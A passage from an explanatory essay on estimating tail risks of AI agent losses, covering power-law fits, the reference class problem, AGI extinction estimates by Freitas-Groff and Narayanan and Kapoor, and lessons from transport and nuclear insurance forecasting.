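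The 26% is the highest rate consistent with the records, so it is a poor estimate of the rate itself. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in drug regulation, where using the upper bound as the frequency can make a side effect that never appeared in trials look more common than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire when the estimates are used in a later decision. Suppose a familiar kind of agent had 5 losses above $1 million in 200 yearly records, which gives an upper bound of about 5%. A board that compared upper bounds would choose it over the new kind, even if good engineering evidence suggested that the new kind was safer.

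Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate that uses all the available information. The estimate then depends heavily on the choice of prior. After ten clean records, a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, gives an average estimate of 1/12, or 8.3%. Jeffreys' prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives 4.5%.

### When predecessors share a model

The rule of three treats ten agents as ten independent trials, but agents may share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which firms build their products. A faulty update to that model could harm every agent that runs on it. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers of foundation models.

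For failures of that kind, all the agents on one model together count as one observation per year. If the ten agents run on three models, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of such a failure is 63%, not 26%. If they all run on one model, the bound is 95%.

Partial correlation has a milder effect. When every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the average of n records is only as steady as the average of this many independent ones:

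n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten agents, the effective number is 3.6 at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.8 at 0.5. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A thousand agents with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective number of about five. This reduction is in addition to the earlier one from giving similar agents more weight.

The 1 in 11 result still holds with this correlation only if the new agent is related to the old ones in the same way as they are to each other, which isn't true of an agent on a fourth model. If agents that share a model tend to have nearly the same loss, the comparison is effectively between four models, and the new agent's chance of setting a record is closer to 1 in 4.

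### A power law through the same ten losses

A power law assumes that each tenfold rise in the loss cuts the exceedance probability by the same factor. Above a threshold u, it has the form:

P(H > x) = s × (x/u)^(−α)

Here s is the share of losses above the threshold, and α is the tail index, which is smaller for heavier tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes the Hill estimator, a standard method for estimating α from the logarithms of the largest losses.

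Four of the ten losses exceed the $20,000 threshold: $35,000, $60,000, $150,000 and $900,000. They are 1.75, 3, 7.5 and 45 times the threshold. The natural logs of these ratios are 0.56, 1.10, 2.01 and 3.81, which add up to 7.48. The estimate of α is the number of losses divided by this sum, so α = 4/7.48 = 0.53.

About 40% of the losses are above the $20,000 threshold, so the 99th percentile is $20,000 × 40^(1/α), or about $20 million, compared with $1.7 million under the lognormal fit. The chance of losing more than $10 million is 1.4%. The chance of losing more than $100 million is 0.42%, about 1,200 times the lognormal figure.

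Chen and Wang's main formula also counts the loss at the threshold. That would make α equal to 5/7.48, or 0.67, and lower the chance of losing more than $10 million to 0.8%.

The sampling error is much larger. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold, or 0.53/2 = 0.27 here. An exact 95% confidence interval for α runs from 0.15 to 1.17. The chance of losing more than $10 million is 16% at the lower end of that interval and 0.03% at the upper end.

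Removing the $900,000 agent shows how much depends on one record:

| | All ten agents | Without the $900,000 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $119,500 | $32,800 |
| Tail index α | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 99th percentile, power law | $20 million | $1.5 million |
| Chance above $10 million, power law | 1.4% | 0.21% |
| Chance above $10 million, lognormal | 0.053% | 0.0002% |

The power-law estimate falls by a factor of seven, and the lognormal estimate by a factor of more than 250. If the power law is closer to the truth, an analyst who missed that one agent would make a much larger error with the lognormal curve.

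### Infinite means

A power law with an α of 1 or less has an infinite mean. Chen and Wang give a simple example. If U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean, even though each of its values is finite. Values of U very close to zero are rare, but they make 1/U so large that the average never settles.

Any sample still has a finite average, but that average tends to rise as the sample grows. With an α of 0.53, collecting ten times as many records would typically make the average about seven times larger. The $119,500 average of the ten agents would then depend mostly on the sample size.

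Such estimates are not unusual for disasters. Chen and Wang cite a tail index of about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and a range of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses.

Infinite means also reverse the usual advice to spread risk. Suppose one insurer covers all the losses of a single agent, while another covers half the losses of each of two independent agents. Chen and Wang report that, for Pareto losses (the simplest power law) with an infinite mean, the second insurer's losses are at least as likely to exceed any given amount. At an α of 0.53, its chance of a very large loss is 38% higher than the first insurer's, because it is exposed to disasters from two agents and paying only half of each loss doesn't reduce its risk enough to offset that.

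### The generalised Pareto distribution and the choice of threshold

The simple power law forces the tail to start in a particular way at the threshold. The generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible. It describes the excess y, the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ. A ξ of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ puts an upper limit on losses. The simple power law is the special case in which β equals ξ times the threshold.

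Analysts use the generalised Pareto distribution because of a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. It shows that, for a very wide class of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold is approximately generalised Pareto, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The threshold is hard to choose because ordinary losses determine the fitted tail if it is too low, and few losses are left to fit if it is too high. For the Hill estimator, Chen and Wang mention a rough practice of using the top 1% to 5% of the sample. Even at 5%, ten agents would supply less than one loss, and 20 losses would require 400 agents.

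Fitting the generalised Pareto distribution to the ten losses by maximum likelihood gives these results:

| Threshold | Losses above it | Tail index α | Chance above $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.35% |
| $20,000 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.27% |
| $35,000 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.14% |

Moving the threshold from $12,000 to $20,000 changes the mean from infinite to finite. With the same $20,000 threshold, the simple power law gives a chance of 1.4%, five times as high as the other fit gives. Both fits use the same four losses, so we can't tell from the losses which fit is better.

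A low threshold is risky because the tail index may change with the size of the loss. For example, the lognormal distribution fitted to the ten agents falls like a power law with an α of 0.4 near $20,000 but 2.5 near $100 million. If losses were lognormal, a power law estimated near $20,000 would greatly exaggerate the chance of a $100 million loss.

### Does crossing a threshold produce a power law?

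A power law would be easier to defend if a known feature of AI systems caused one. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes such a cause. In its model, a quantity *a*, such as a system's computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, varies at random. While *a* is below a critical value *c*, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. When *a* rises above *c*, the system jumps to a different state, and the loss depends on which state that is. Perrier concludes that the chance of a very large loss closely matches the chance of crossing *c*, and that large losses roughly follow a power law.

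The first part of the proof assumes that the loss grows without limit as a approaches c from above, so the worst outcomes occur just past the critical value. Suppose the loss is 1/(a − c). It exceeds y only when a is above c by less than 1/y, and if a has a smooth distribution, the chance of that is roughly proportional to 1/y. The loss therefore has a power-law tail with index 1, for the same reason that 1/U does. But the chance of exceeding y shrinks towards zero as y grows, so it doesn't match the chance of crossing c.

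Perrier's worked example doesn't satisfy this assumption. It uses the potential V(x) = x³ − ax, a textbook model of sudden change with c at zero. When a is positive, the stable state is x = √(a/3), which starts at zero and grows slowly as a increases. If the loss is proportional to x, it exceeds y only when a exceeds some multiple of y², so a huge loss requires a huge a. If a follows a normal curve, the loss has an even thinner tail than a normal curve. If a follows a power law with index k, the loss follows one with index 2k.

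The power law in this example therefore comes from assuming that a follows a power law, as Perrier partly acknowledges by requiring a "suitable tail". The example also has no stable state when a is negative, so it lacks the safe state from which the system is supposed to jump.

Perrier's theorem shows that a threshold can produce power-law losses if harm rises steeply enough just past it, or if the underlying quantity already has a heavy tail. Perrier does not measure either condition in AI systems, so the theorem is a reason to check for a heavy tail but not much evidence that one exists.

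### The argument against point forecasts

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that single-number forecasts are unsuitable for heavy-tailed risks. They wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, in a dispute with the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues over failed forecasts of deaths.

They start from the law of large numbers, under which a sample average approaches the true mean as data accumulate. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite mean. If α is between 1 and 2, a finite mean exists, but the average can approach it extremely slowly. They calculate that when α is about 1.13, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a normal distribution. As a cautious rule, they treat anything with an α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice.

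A single forecast proves little, whether or not it is accurate. Most outcomes fall well below the mean, so a forecaster who ignores disasters will look right nearly every year. Adding records of ordinary outcomes doesn't solve this, because they contain little information about extremes.

This is a strong objection to giving the retailer's board an expected loss. A risk profile is a whole distribution, but Taleb and colleagues object to some distributions too. An empirical exceedance curve stops at the largest recorded loss, and small errors in probability can be expensive. For the ten agents, the lognormal and power-law chances of losing more than $100 million differ by only about 0.4 percentage points, but that difference adds at least $420,000 a year to the expected loss, more than three times the agents' average loss. Taleb and colleagues quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's view that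 "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard", and add that the problem is worse than that.

They recommend estimating the tail index α instead, because it is steadier than the average. In the invented data, if the worst agent had lost $9 million instead of $900,000, the average loss would be almost eight times larger, while α would fall only from 0.53 to 0.41.

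Ioannidis and colleagues objected that an earlier study of pandemics had included only large ones. Taleb and colleagues answered that tail estimation is supposed to use extremes, and that the study covered pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths. They also drew nine random subsets of 30 from its 72 pandemics, and the estimates of α remained stable. That is good evidence for pandemics, but each subset had 30 large events, while the retailer's analyst has only four, which leave α uncertain by half its value.

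### What bounds, quantiles and pooling can recover

The harm an AI agent can cause has a finite limit, so the mean harm is finite too. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, call this mean a "shadow mean" because it isn't visible in the data. They stretch the scale near the limit so that the transformed losses have no upper limit, estimate the tail on that scale, and then transform it back.

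For the simple power law, a cruder calculation than Taleb and Cirillo's counts any loss above the limit as equal to the limit. With a limit of $100 million, it gives an expected yearly loss of about $900,000, compared with about $800,000 from their smoother method. The cruder figure rises to $2.6 million with a limit of $1 billion and to $7.7 million with a limit of $10 billion. A limit makes the mean finite, but the estimate then depends more on the limit than on the data. The retailer can't lose more than the firm is worth, but harm to customers and strangers can exceed that amount, and nobody has a good figure for its upper limit.

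An insurance policy has a definite limit, which makes it much easier to price. If the insurer pays at most $5 million a year, its expected payment is about $220,000 under the power law and $114,000 under the lognormal curve. The insurer can manage that twofold difference by adding a margin. But the limit protects only the insurer, and others still bear any harm above $5 million. Taleb and Cirillo also point out that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, may hold many limited contracts on the same source of risk. A thousand such policies on agents that share one model could together cost $5 billion.

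Insured losses also obscure the true loss above the policy limit and below the deductible, as Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) note in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. If the $900,000 record were really a payment at a policy limit, the analyst would know only that the loss was at least that large. The estimate of α would fall to 0.40, and the estimated chance of losing more than $10 million would rise from 1.4% to 3.3%.

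Percentiles exist even when the mean doesn't. Expected shortfall, the average loss within a chosen worst fraction of cases, is infinite under the simple power law. One substitute is median shortfall, the median loss in those same cases, which *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) applies to bank losses. Here, the median shortfall for the worst 5% of years is $3.6 million. That figure would be the same if losses in the very worst years were a hundred times larger, so median shortfall is steadier than an average but can fail to reflect a catastrophe.

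A percentile that exists may still be impossible to estimate. The 99th percentile of the simple power law runs from about $470,000 to $2 quadrillion across the 95% confidence interval for α, and the upper figure is many times the world's yearly output. Even when the mean is finite, N observations from a Pareto model can't generally support an estimate of expected shortfall for probabilities below some constant divided by N, according to *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017).

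Pooling addresses this shortage if agents of several kinds share a tail index, because all their large losses can then be used to estimate it. With 100 losses above the threshold instead of four, the standard error of an α of 0.53 would fall to 0.05. The chance of losing more than $10 million would then lie between about 0.75% and 2.8%, assuming that the share of losses above $20,000 was known.

Henderson and colleagues instead pool events of different sizes, combining more than 150 smaller cyber events with four catastrophes on the assumption that one process produced them all. A power law fits, but the larger sample still doesn't rule out a lognormal distribution. They estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data would occur once in 206 years on average. The standard deviation of that estimate across resampled versions of the data is 621 years, so it remains very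 imprecise even with pooling.

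## Which earlier systems count as comparable

Pooling gives the retailer's analyst more large losses to work with, but only if the pooled systems are comparable to the new agent. The agent belongs to several classes at once. It is a customer-service chatbot, a piece of enterprise software that can move money, a worker who issues refunds, and one of the first products on a new generation of model. Suppose the analyst finds these invented records of losses above $1 million in a year:

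| Class | Record | Chance for the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbots | 1 in 400 | 0.25% |
| Enterprise software that can move money | 12 in 600 | 2% |
| Employees who issue refunds | 3 in 10,000 | 3% |
| First products on a new model | 2 in 25 | 8% |

The employees' figure is adjusted for workload. If one person handles 20,000 conversations a year, the agent does the work of 100 people. If each person has a 0.03% chance of causing such a loss, the chance of at least one among 100 people is about 3%.

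All four records can be accurate, yet the highest estimate is 32 times the lowest. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1876 using the case of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. Smith's chance of reaching sixty-one depends on whether we count him among Englishmen, fifty-year-olds or people with consumption. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For the retailer that might be the 25 first products, but two losses in 25 records are compatible with any rate from about 1% to 26%. The agent also belongs to the overlap of the three software classes, but the analyst has no records there, and Reichenbach's only advice for such a case was to collect some.

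### Why no definition of probability avoids the problem

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have their own versions of this problem. Many people see it as a difficulty only for frequentists, who define a probability as the share of cases in a class that have some outcome.

The classical interpretation of probability divides the possibilities into equally likely cases. The retailer's chance of a large loss is one half if the cases are "large loss" and "no large loss", but one third if they are "large loss", "small loss" and "no loss". On the logical interpretation, probability is the support that evidence gives to a claim, and evidence that the agent is a chatbot supports a different figure from evidence that it can move money. On the propensity interpretation, probability is the tendency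 of a set-up to produce an outcome. The set-up could be the model alone, or the model together with this retailer's customers and refund rules.

Subjectivists define probability as a person's degree of belief. A pure subjectivist requires only that each person's beliefs be consistent, so one board member can assign a probability of 0.25% and another 8% without either making a mistake. This avoids the problem, but Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why probability should guide decisions. If the subjectivist adds a rule that beliefs must follow known frequencies, the board has to choose among the four rows again.

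Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. There is one chance of a large loss given that the agent is a chatbot and another given that it runs on a new model, but there is no unconditional "true" chance. He concedes that we still have to decide which conditional probability to act on. The formula in the first section is already conditional, since it gives the chance of harm given the features z. Deciding which features to include in z is the same as choosing a class.

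### The case against a reference class for extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use the problem of choosing comparable cases to criticize estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgment, and they find all three inadequate for extinction.

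Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against induction depends on how closely past events resemble the one being forecast. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is accurate enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to forecast this way. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone may have looked unique because no country had left by 2015, but that it could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI has far less in common with past events than any of these cases. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone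 will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They contrast AI with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, and there is no comparable theory of these.

Some of these premises also apply to ordinary harms. The retailer's agent has no uniquely correct class either, and no physical law connects how often $500 mistakes happen to how often $100 million ones do. But wrong refunds and leaked data have happened many times, so the premise that the event is like no other does not apply to them. That premise becomes relevant again if a new agent can do something that no earlier agent could.

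Their premise about track records applies here only to the largest losses. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Under the log score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. That figure assumes events whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters disagree on only one event in a hundred. The error is much easier to detect with many records of the same rare event. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 independent agents a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million in a year, when the true chance is one in a million. There will almost certainly be no such losses, but the forecaster's estimates imply only a 0.004% chance of that. Nobody could run this check for extinction, and few analysts will ever have enough records to run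 it for losses above $100 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy, where governments must justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected. They accept that forecasts may help companies, so the retailer's board can use a rough estimate that would be a poor basis for a law. Customers who bear part of the harm could still reasonably ask for a better justification.

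### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, attempts the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. He collects reference classes for human extinction caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that surpasses people across most kinds of thinking. He uses them to set a prior that people can adjust in response to other arguments. His estimates for a fifty-year period are:

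| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The species class has its own reference class problem, because one event gives rates that differ by a factor of about 600 depending on what is counted. About half of all megafauna (large animal) species died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only newly intelligent species, the rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other primate that has caused an extinction, so he also averages over all eight great ape species, which gives 6.25%, and over 450 primate species, which gives 0.11%. If he counts genera (groups of related species) instead, the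 three rates become 67%, 16.8% and 0.93%.

He then estimates how much of this damage an AGI could do in fifty years. If it acted no faster than a biological species, it would cause almost none of the damage that humans caused over millennia. If its speed depended on its computing power, it could cause all of that damage in fifty years. He gives these two assumptions equal weight.

Freitas-Groff lists inventions that could have seemed capable of causing extinction at the time. None caused extinction, so the estimate depends on the prior and the number of inventions. He uses Jeffreys' prior, under which the average estimate after n inventions without an extinction is 1/(2n + 2). Over a ten-year period, the inventions form about ten categories, which gives an estimate of 4.5%, the same as for ten agents with no loss above $1 million. Counting inventions individually raises n to about 90 and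 lowers the estimate to 0.5%. Neither count is clearly right, and Freitas-Groff admits that his definition of a threatening invention is subjective.

The remaining classes are weaker comparisons. Known threats include asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks, all of which lack an AGI's ability to pursue a goal. Rates for product defects range from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall, to about 1 in 5 billion, the chance of dying from recalled meat. For AI systems to date, he fits several curves to deaths in an incident database and extrapolates to eight billion deaths. No curve passes a goodness-of-fit test, and he considers the class uninformative about extinction.

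Freitas-Groff combines the classes using weights set by judgment. He gives the most weight to the species class, followed by known threats, and reduces the weight of estimates that largely repeat one another. The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean alone changes the overall fifty-year figure by a factor of more than 100, because high estimates dominate the arithmetic mean and very low ones pull down the geometric mean. For 10% and 0.001%, for example, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. He calculates the geometric mean from odds and replaces zeros with the smallest other estimate, since a single zero would make the mean zero.

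His headline range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He does not derive either end, but his tables contain figures close to both. The 16.8% for great ape genera and the highest ten-year estimate in the species class, 16.5%, are both about 1 in 6. He gets the 16.5% by multiplying the 67% loss of genera by a 24.7% chance that, within ten years, the available computation would grow by as much as humans had performed up to the megafauna extinctions. The figures near the low end are the ten-year geometric mean for all classes, about 1 in 14,000, and the highest ten-year estimate for a known threat, about 1 in 9,000.

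He also estimates that AGI might control 5% to 60% of current human resources. Some of that arithmetic is unreliable. His fifty-year mean for AI's share of the economy is 30.5%, although every estimate he lists for it is above 50%.

In the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested another comparison class, the other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens*, because they competed with it for more of the same resources than mammoths did. Freitas-Groff replied that *Homo sapiens* may have driven one of roughly 18 such species to extinction, or about 6%. He left the class out because the rate was too unclear, but gave the general species class more weight because the two rates looked similar. He also wrote that his final estimates were higher than his priors.

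### Making a decision with a wide range

The top of Freitas-Groff's range is almost 1,700 times the bottom, which shows how far the answer can move when a reasonable person changes the class or the method of averaging. The range isn't a confidence interval, because the method doesn't give a probability that the true value lies inside it. It also leaves out some of his own results, including the 67% for humans alone.

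Such a range can still settle a decision if every value in it leads to the same choice. Suppose a safeguard costs the retailer $50,000 a year and would prevent a $10 million loss. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of that loss is above 0.5%. If the classes give estimates from 1% to 17%, the board should buy the safeguard whichever class is best. If they give estimates from 0.01% to 17%, the decision depends on how much weight the board gives each class, and more precise arithmetic within any one class won't help.

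Freitas-Groff makes a similar case for his exercise. He concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as a remote possibility, but that most of the classes don't support a chance above one half. A skeptic can reject this conclusion because it depends on which classes Freitas-Groff chose to collect. It is easier to defend his more modest claim that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low answer. For instance, people who expect a high chance of extinction must rely heavily on what humans did to other animals.

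### Ways to choose a class

Critics call it "reference class tennis" when each side answers the other's comparison with a different one. An analyst can limit this by writing down the reference class before seeing the outcomes. Someone who already knows which agent lost $900,000 can define similarity to get a high or a low estimate, as in the earlier weighting example. Choosing the class first doesn't make it a good one, and it is difficult in AI because anyone qualified to choose has probably heard about the worst incidents.

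Averaging over classes avoids having to pick one. For the four rows in the first table, equal weights give an arithmetic mean of 3.3% and a geometric mean, taken on the odds, of 1.9%. The arithmetic mean is correct if each weight is the probability that a row gives the right rate for this agent. The geometric mean comes from work on combining different people's forecasts, and it is not obvious that reference classes can be treated the same way. The average also depends on how the analyst divides the classes. Splitting chatbots into retail and banking, with the same rate in each, would lower the arithmetic mean to 2.7% without adding information.

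In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong proposed a procedure for forecasting from experts' comparisons. Each expert lists similar past situations, rates how similar each is to the new one, and matches each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't adjust it to fit a hunch. They tested the procedure on decisions in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

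This is useful evidence that structure improves comparisons, but the experts were choosing among a few possible decisions, not estimating the chance of a rare loss. The retailer could use the method to predict whether fraudsters will target the agent in its first year. It would help much less in deciding whether the chance of a $100 million loss is 0.04% or 0.4%, because few people have direct experience of two similar agents, let alone two that failed disastrously.

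The remaining option is to keep whichever features improve predictions for systems that were not used to fit the model. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A class would be fully satisfactory only if no further division of it changed the rate, and nobody can check every possible division with finite data. A vendor with 50,000 deployed agents could make sure that its forecasts are accurate on average for retail agents, agents with high refund limits and many other groups, but the retailer cannot do this with one agent and ten predecessors.

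With so few systems, irrelevant features can easily look important. Suppose the analyst records 20 unrelated features, each present in five of the ten agents, and none has any effect on losses. The chance that at least one feature is present in all three of the worst agents is still 82%. Testing on held-out agents would expose some of these coincidences, but each test has only one outcome, and only one of the ten includes the $900,000 loss. The method is therefore more promising for estimating the frequency of small incidents than the size of large ones.

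### Features that make AI systems similar

When the data can't choose the features, the analyst needs a reason to expect each one to affect harm. Five are good candidates for AI systems:

- **Capability** is what the system can do and how reliably. Better capability reduces some mistakes, but it can also enable harms that a weaker system couldn't cause.
- **Autonomy** is how much the system does before a person checks it. An agent that drafts refunds for approval gives staff a chance to stop an error, while one that pays them directly may repeat the error all night.
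- **Access to tools** determines which errors have effects outside the conversation. Tools include payment systems, customer databases and email.
- **Scale** includes both the number of conversations and the number of copies that share a fault. More conversations bring more independent incidents, but they can also make a single incident larger if one bad update affects them all.
- **Safeguards** include refund limits, fraud checks, logs and the ability to shut the agent down. The analyst should record whether they worked in practice, because two firms with the same written policy may enforce it very differently.

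These features interact, so counting matches can mislead. An agent that matches the retailer's agent on everything except access to payments is a poor guide to refund losses, though it may be a good guide to losses from bad advice. Regulators have legal tests for whether a medical device is equivalent to an earlier product, but the retailer's analyst has to decide which differences matter.

Two products can share a foundation model and still differ too much in risk to be comparable. Suppose a model accepts 5% of forged receipts. One firm uses it in an agent that pays refunds, and fraudsters submit 20,000 forged receipts in a year. The agent accepts 1,000 of them, and at $300 each the firm loses $300,000. A separate fraud check that catches 90% of the accepted forgeries would reduce the loss to $30,000. Another firm uses the same model to answer questions about opening hours. The model still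 has the weakness, but fraudsters have no reason to exploit it because the product can't pay out money.

The two products could still fail together after a faulty update to the model. Knowing the model therefore helps identify some causes of harm, but the product around it largely determines how often people trigger those causes and how severe the harm is.

This suggests using different classes for different parts of the estimate. The retailer could use records of other products on the same model to estimate the share of forgeries the agent accepts, and records of any service that pays refunds, including those with human staff, to estimate the number of attempts. It would base the size of each loss on its own refund limits. Each class then needs to match the new agent in only one respect, so more records are usable. But multiplying the parts assumes they don't affect one another, and fraudsters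 who discover that an agent accepts forged receipts will send more of them.

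## How such forecasts have fared for projects, reactors and cyber losses

Transport planners, nuclear insurers and cyber insurers have all had to estimate losses from a limited set of earlier cases, and some of the outcomes are now known. Transport planners had hundreds of finished projects to learn from, while nuclear insurers had almost no accidents. A recent study of cyber losses uses many small events as evidence about large ones.

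### Transport projects and the Edinburgh trams

Flyvbjerg's 2006 article draws on 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries. After adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planners expected when they decided to build. Bridges and tunnels cost 34% more and roads 20% more. The overruns did not shrink over the 70 years of records, so old projects were still a fair guide to new ones.

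In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used records of past projects to write guidance for Britain's Department for Transport. Planners add a percentage, called an uplift, to their base cost estimate. For rail, a 40% uplift gives a 50% chance of staying within budget, and a 57% uplift gives an 80% chance.

In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup and Partners Scotland applied these uplifts to Line 2, a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The trams opened in May 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million. The table gives that cost in 2004 prices.

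| | Cost | Above base estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | £256 million | |
| Original forecast, with contingency | £320 million | 25% |
| Reference class forecast, even chance | £357 million | 40% |
| Reference class forecast, 80% chance | £400 million | 57% |
| Outcome | £628 million | 145% |

The comparison is rough, because the city merged much of Line 2 with part of another line and then cut the combined scheme short. The reference class forecast was still closer to the actual cost than the original forecast, but the trams cost £228 million more than even its cautious figure.

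One project in five should end up above the 80th percentile, so a single such outcome doesn't show that the forecast was badly calibrated. The size of the overrun, 145%, is more troubling. A lognormal curve drawn through the two uplifts gives an overrun that large a chance of about 1 in 50,000. A normal curve with the average and standard deviation that Flyvbjerg reports for rail, 45% and 38%, gives about 1 in 220. The two uplifts fix the middle of the distribution but don't determine how likely extreme overruns are.

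The review itself gave a reason to expect the forecast to be inaccurate. The uplifts came from the right kind of project, but they measure overruns from the decision to build, and Line 2 was still at the business-case stage, when more can go wrong. The retailer's analyst would make a similar mistake by comparing a half-built agent with records of agents that had already passed their final tests.

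In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on data from real projects. They found it more accurate for both cost and time than common alternatives, such as simulating a project's separate activities or extrapolating from its progress so far. This supports using reference classes to forecast typical outcomes, but average accuracy is weak evidence of how well the method predicts the rare project that costs several times its budget.

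### What a power law does to the uplift

Cost overruns on IT projects have a worse tail. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues examined 5,392 projects and found that the overruns follow a power law. They suggest this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one can cause problems in others. Their simulation of such chain reactions also produced very large overruns.

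An invented example shows the effect on budgets. Suppose one project in five overruns by more than 50%, and that overruns above 50% follow a power law. The uplift a planner needs then depends on the tail index α:

| Chance of staying within budget | Uplift if α = 3 | Uplift if α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 63% | 79% |
| 95% | 79% | 126% |
| 99% | 136% | 368% |
| 99.9% | 292% | 1,710% |

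A planner who looks only at the 80% row can't tell the two kinds of project apart. If α is 1.5, a project that exceeds its 50% uplift overruns its original budget by 150% on average. A firm with five equal projects should expect one to exceed its uplift, by an average of that project's entire original budget. If α is 1 or less, the average excess is infinite, and no percentage added to each budget will cover the firm's expected costs.

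### How insurers and engineers estimated reactor accidents

Nuclear insurers and government engineers both had to estimate how often serious accidents would happen from very few past accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Reactor Safety Study, a US government study from 1975, estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. According to the 2025 paper, a 1992 retrospective showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

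That source credits the 1 in 400 figure to Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), whose *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* is about paying to dismantle old plants. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, from the same year, explains how to derive an accident frequency from an insurance premium. It uses a method that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented at a licensing hearing in 1973.

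Insurers charged $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover between $40 million and $95 million. Expenses took 42% of the premium, which left $580 for claims. If the insurers expected to break even, they put the yearly chance of an accident that used up this cover at 580/1,000,000, or about 1 in 1,700. The same calculation works for every band of cover:

| Damage outside the plant | Premium per $1 million of cover | Implied chance per reactor-year |
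|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | 1 in 106 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | 1 in 265 |
| $11–20 million | $3,250 | 1 in 531 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,724 |

The right-hand column is a rough exceedance curve, but the insurers did not fit it to past losses. Wood explains that their record was too short for statistics, so they set their rates by judgment. *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*, a later paper from the pool American Nuclear Insurers, still described the pool's process as primarily qualitative.

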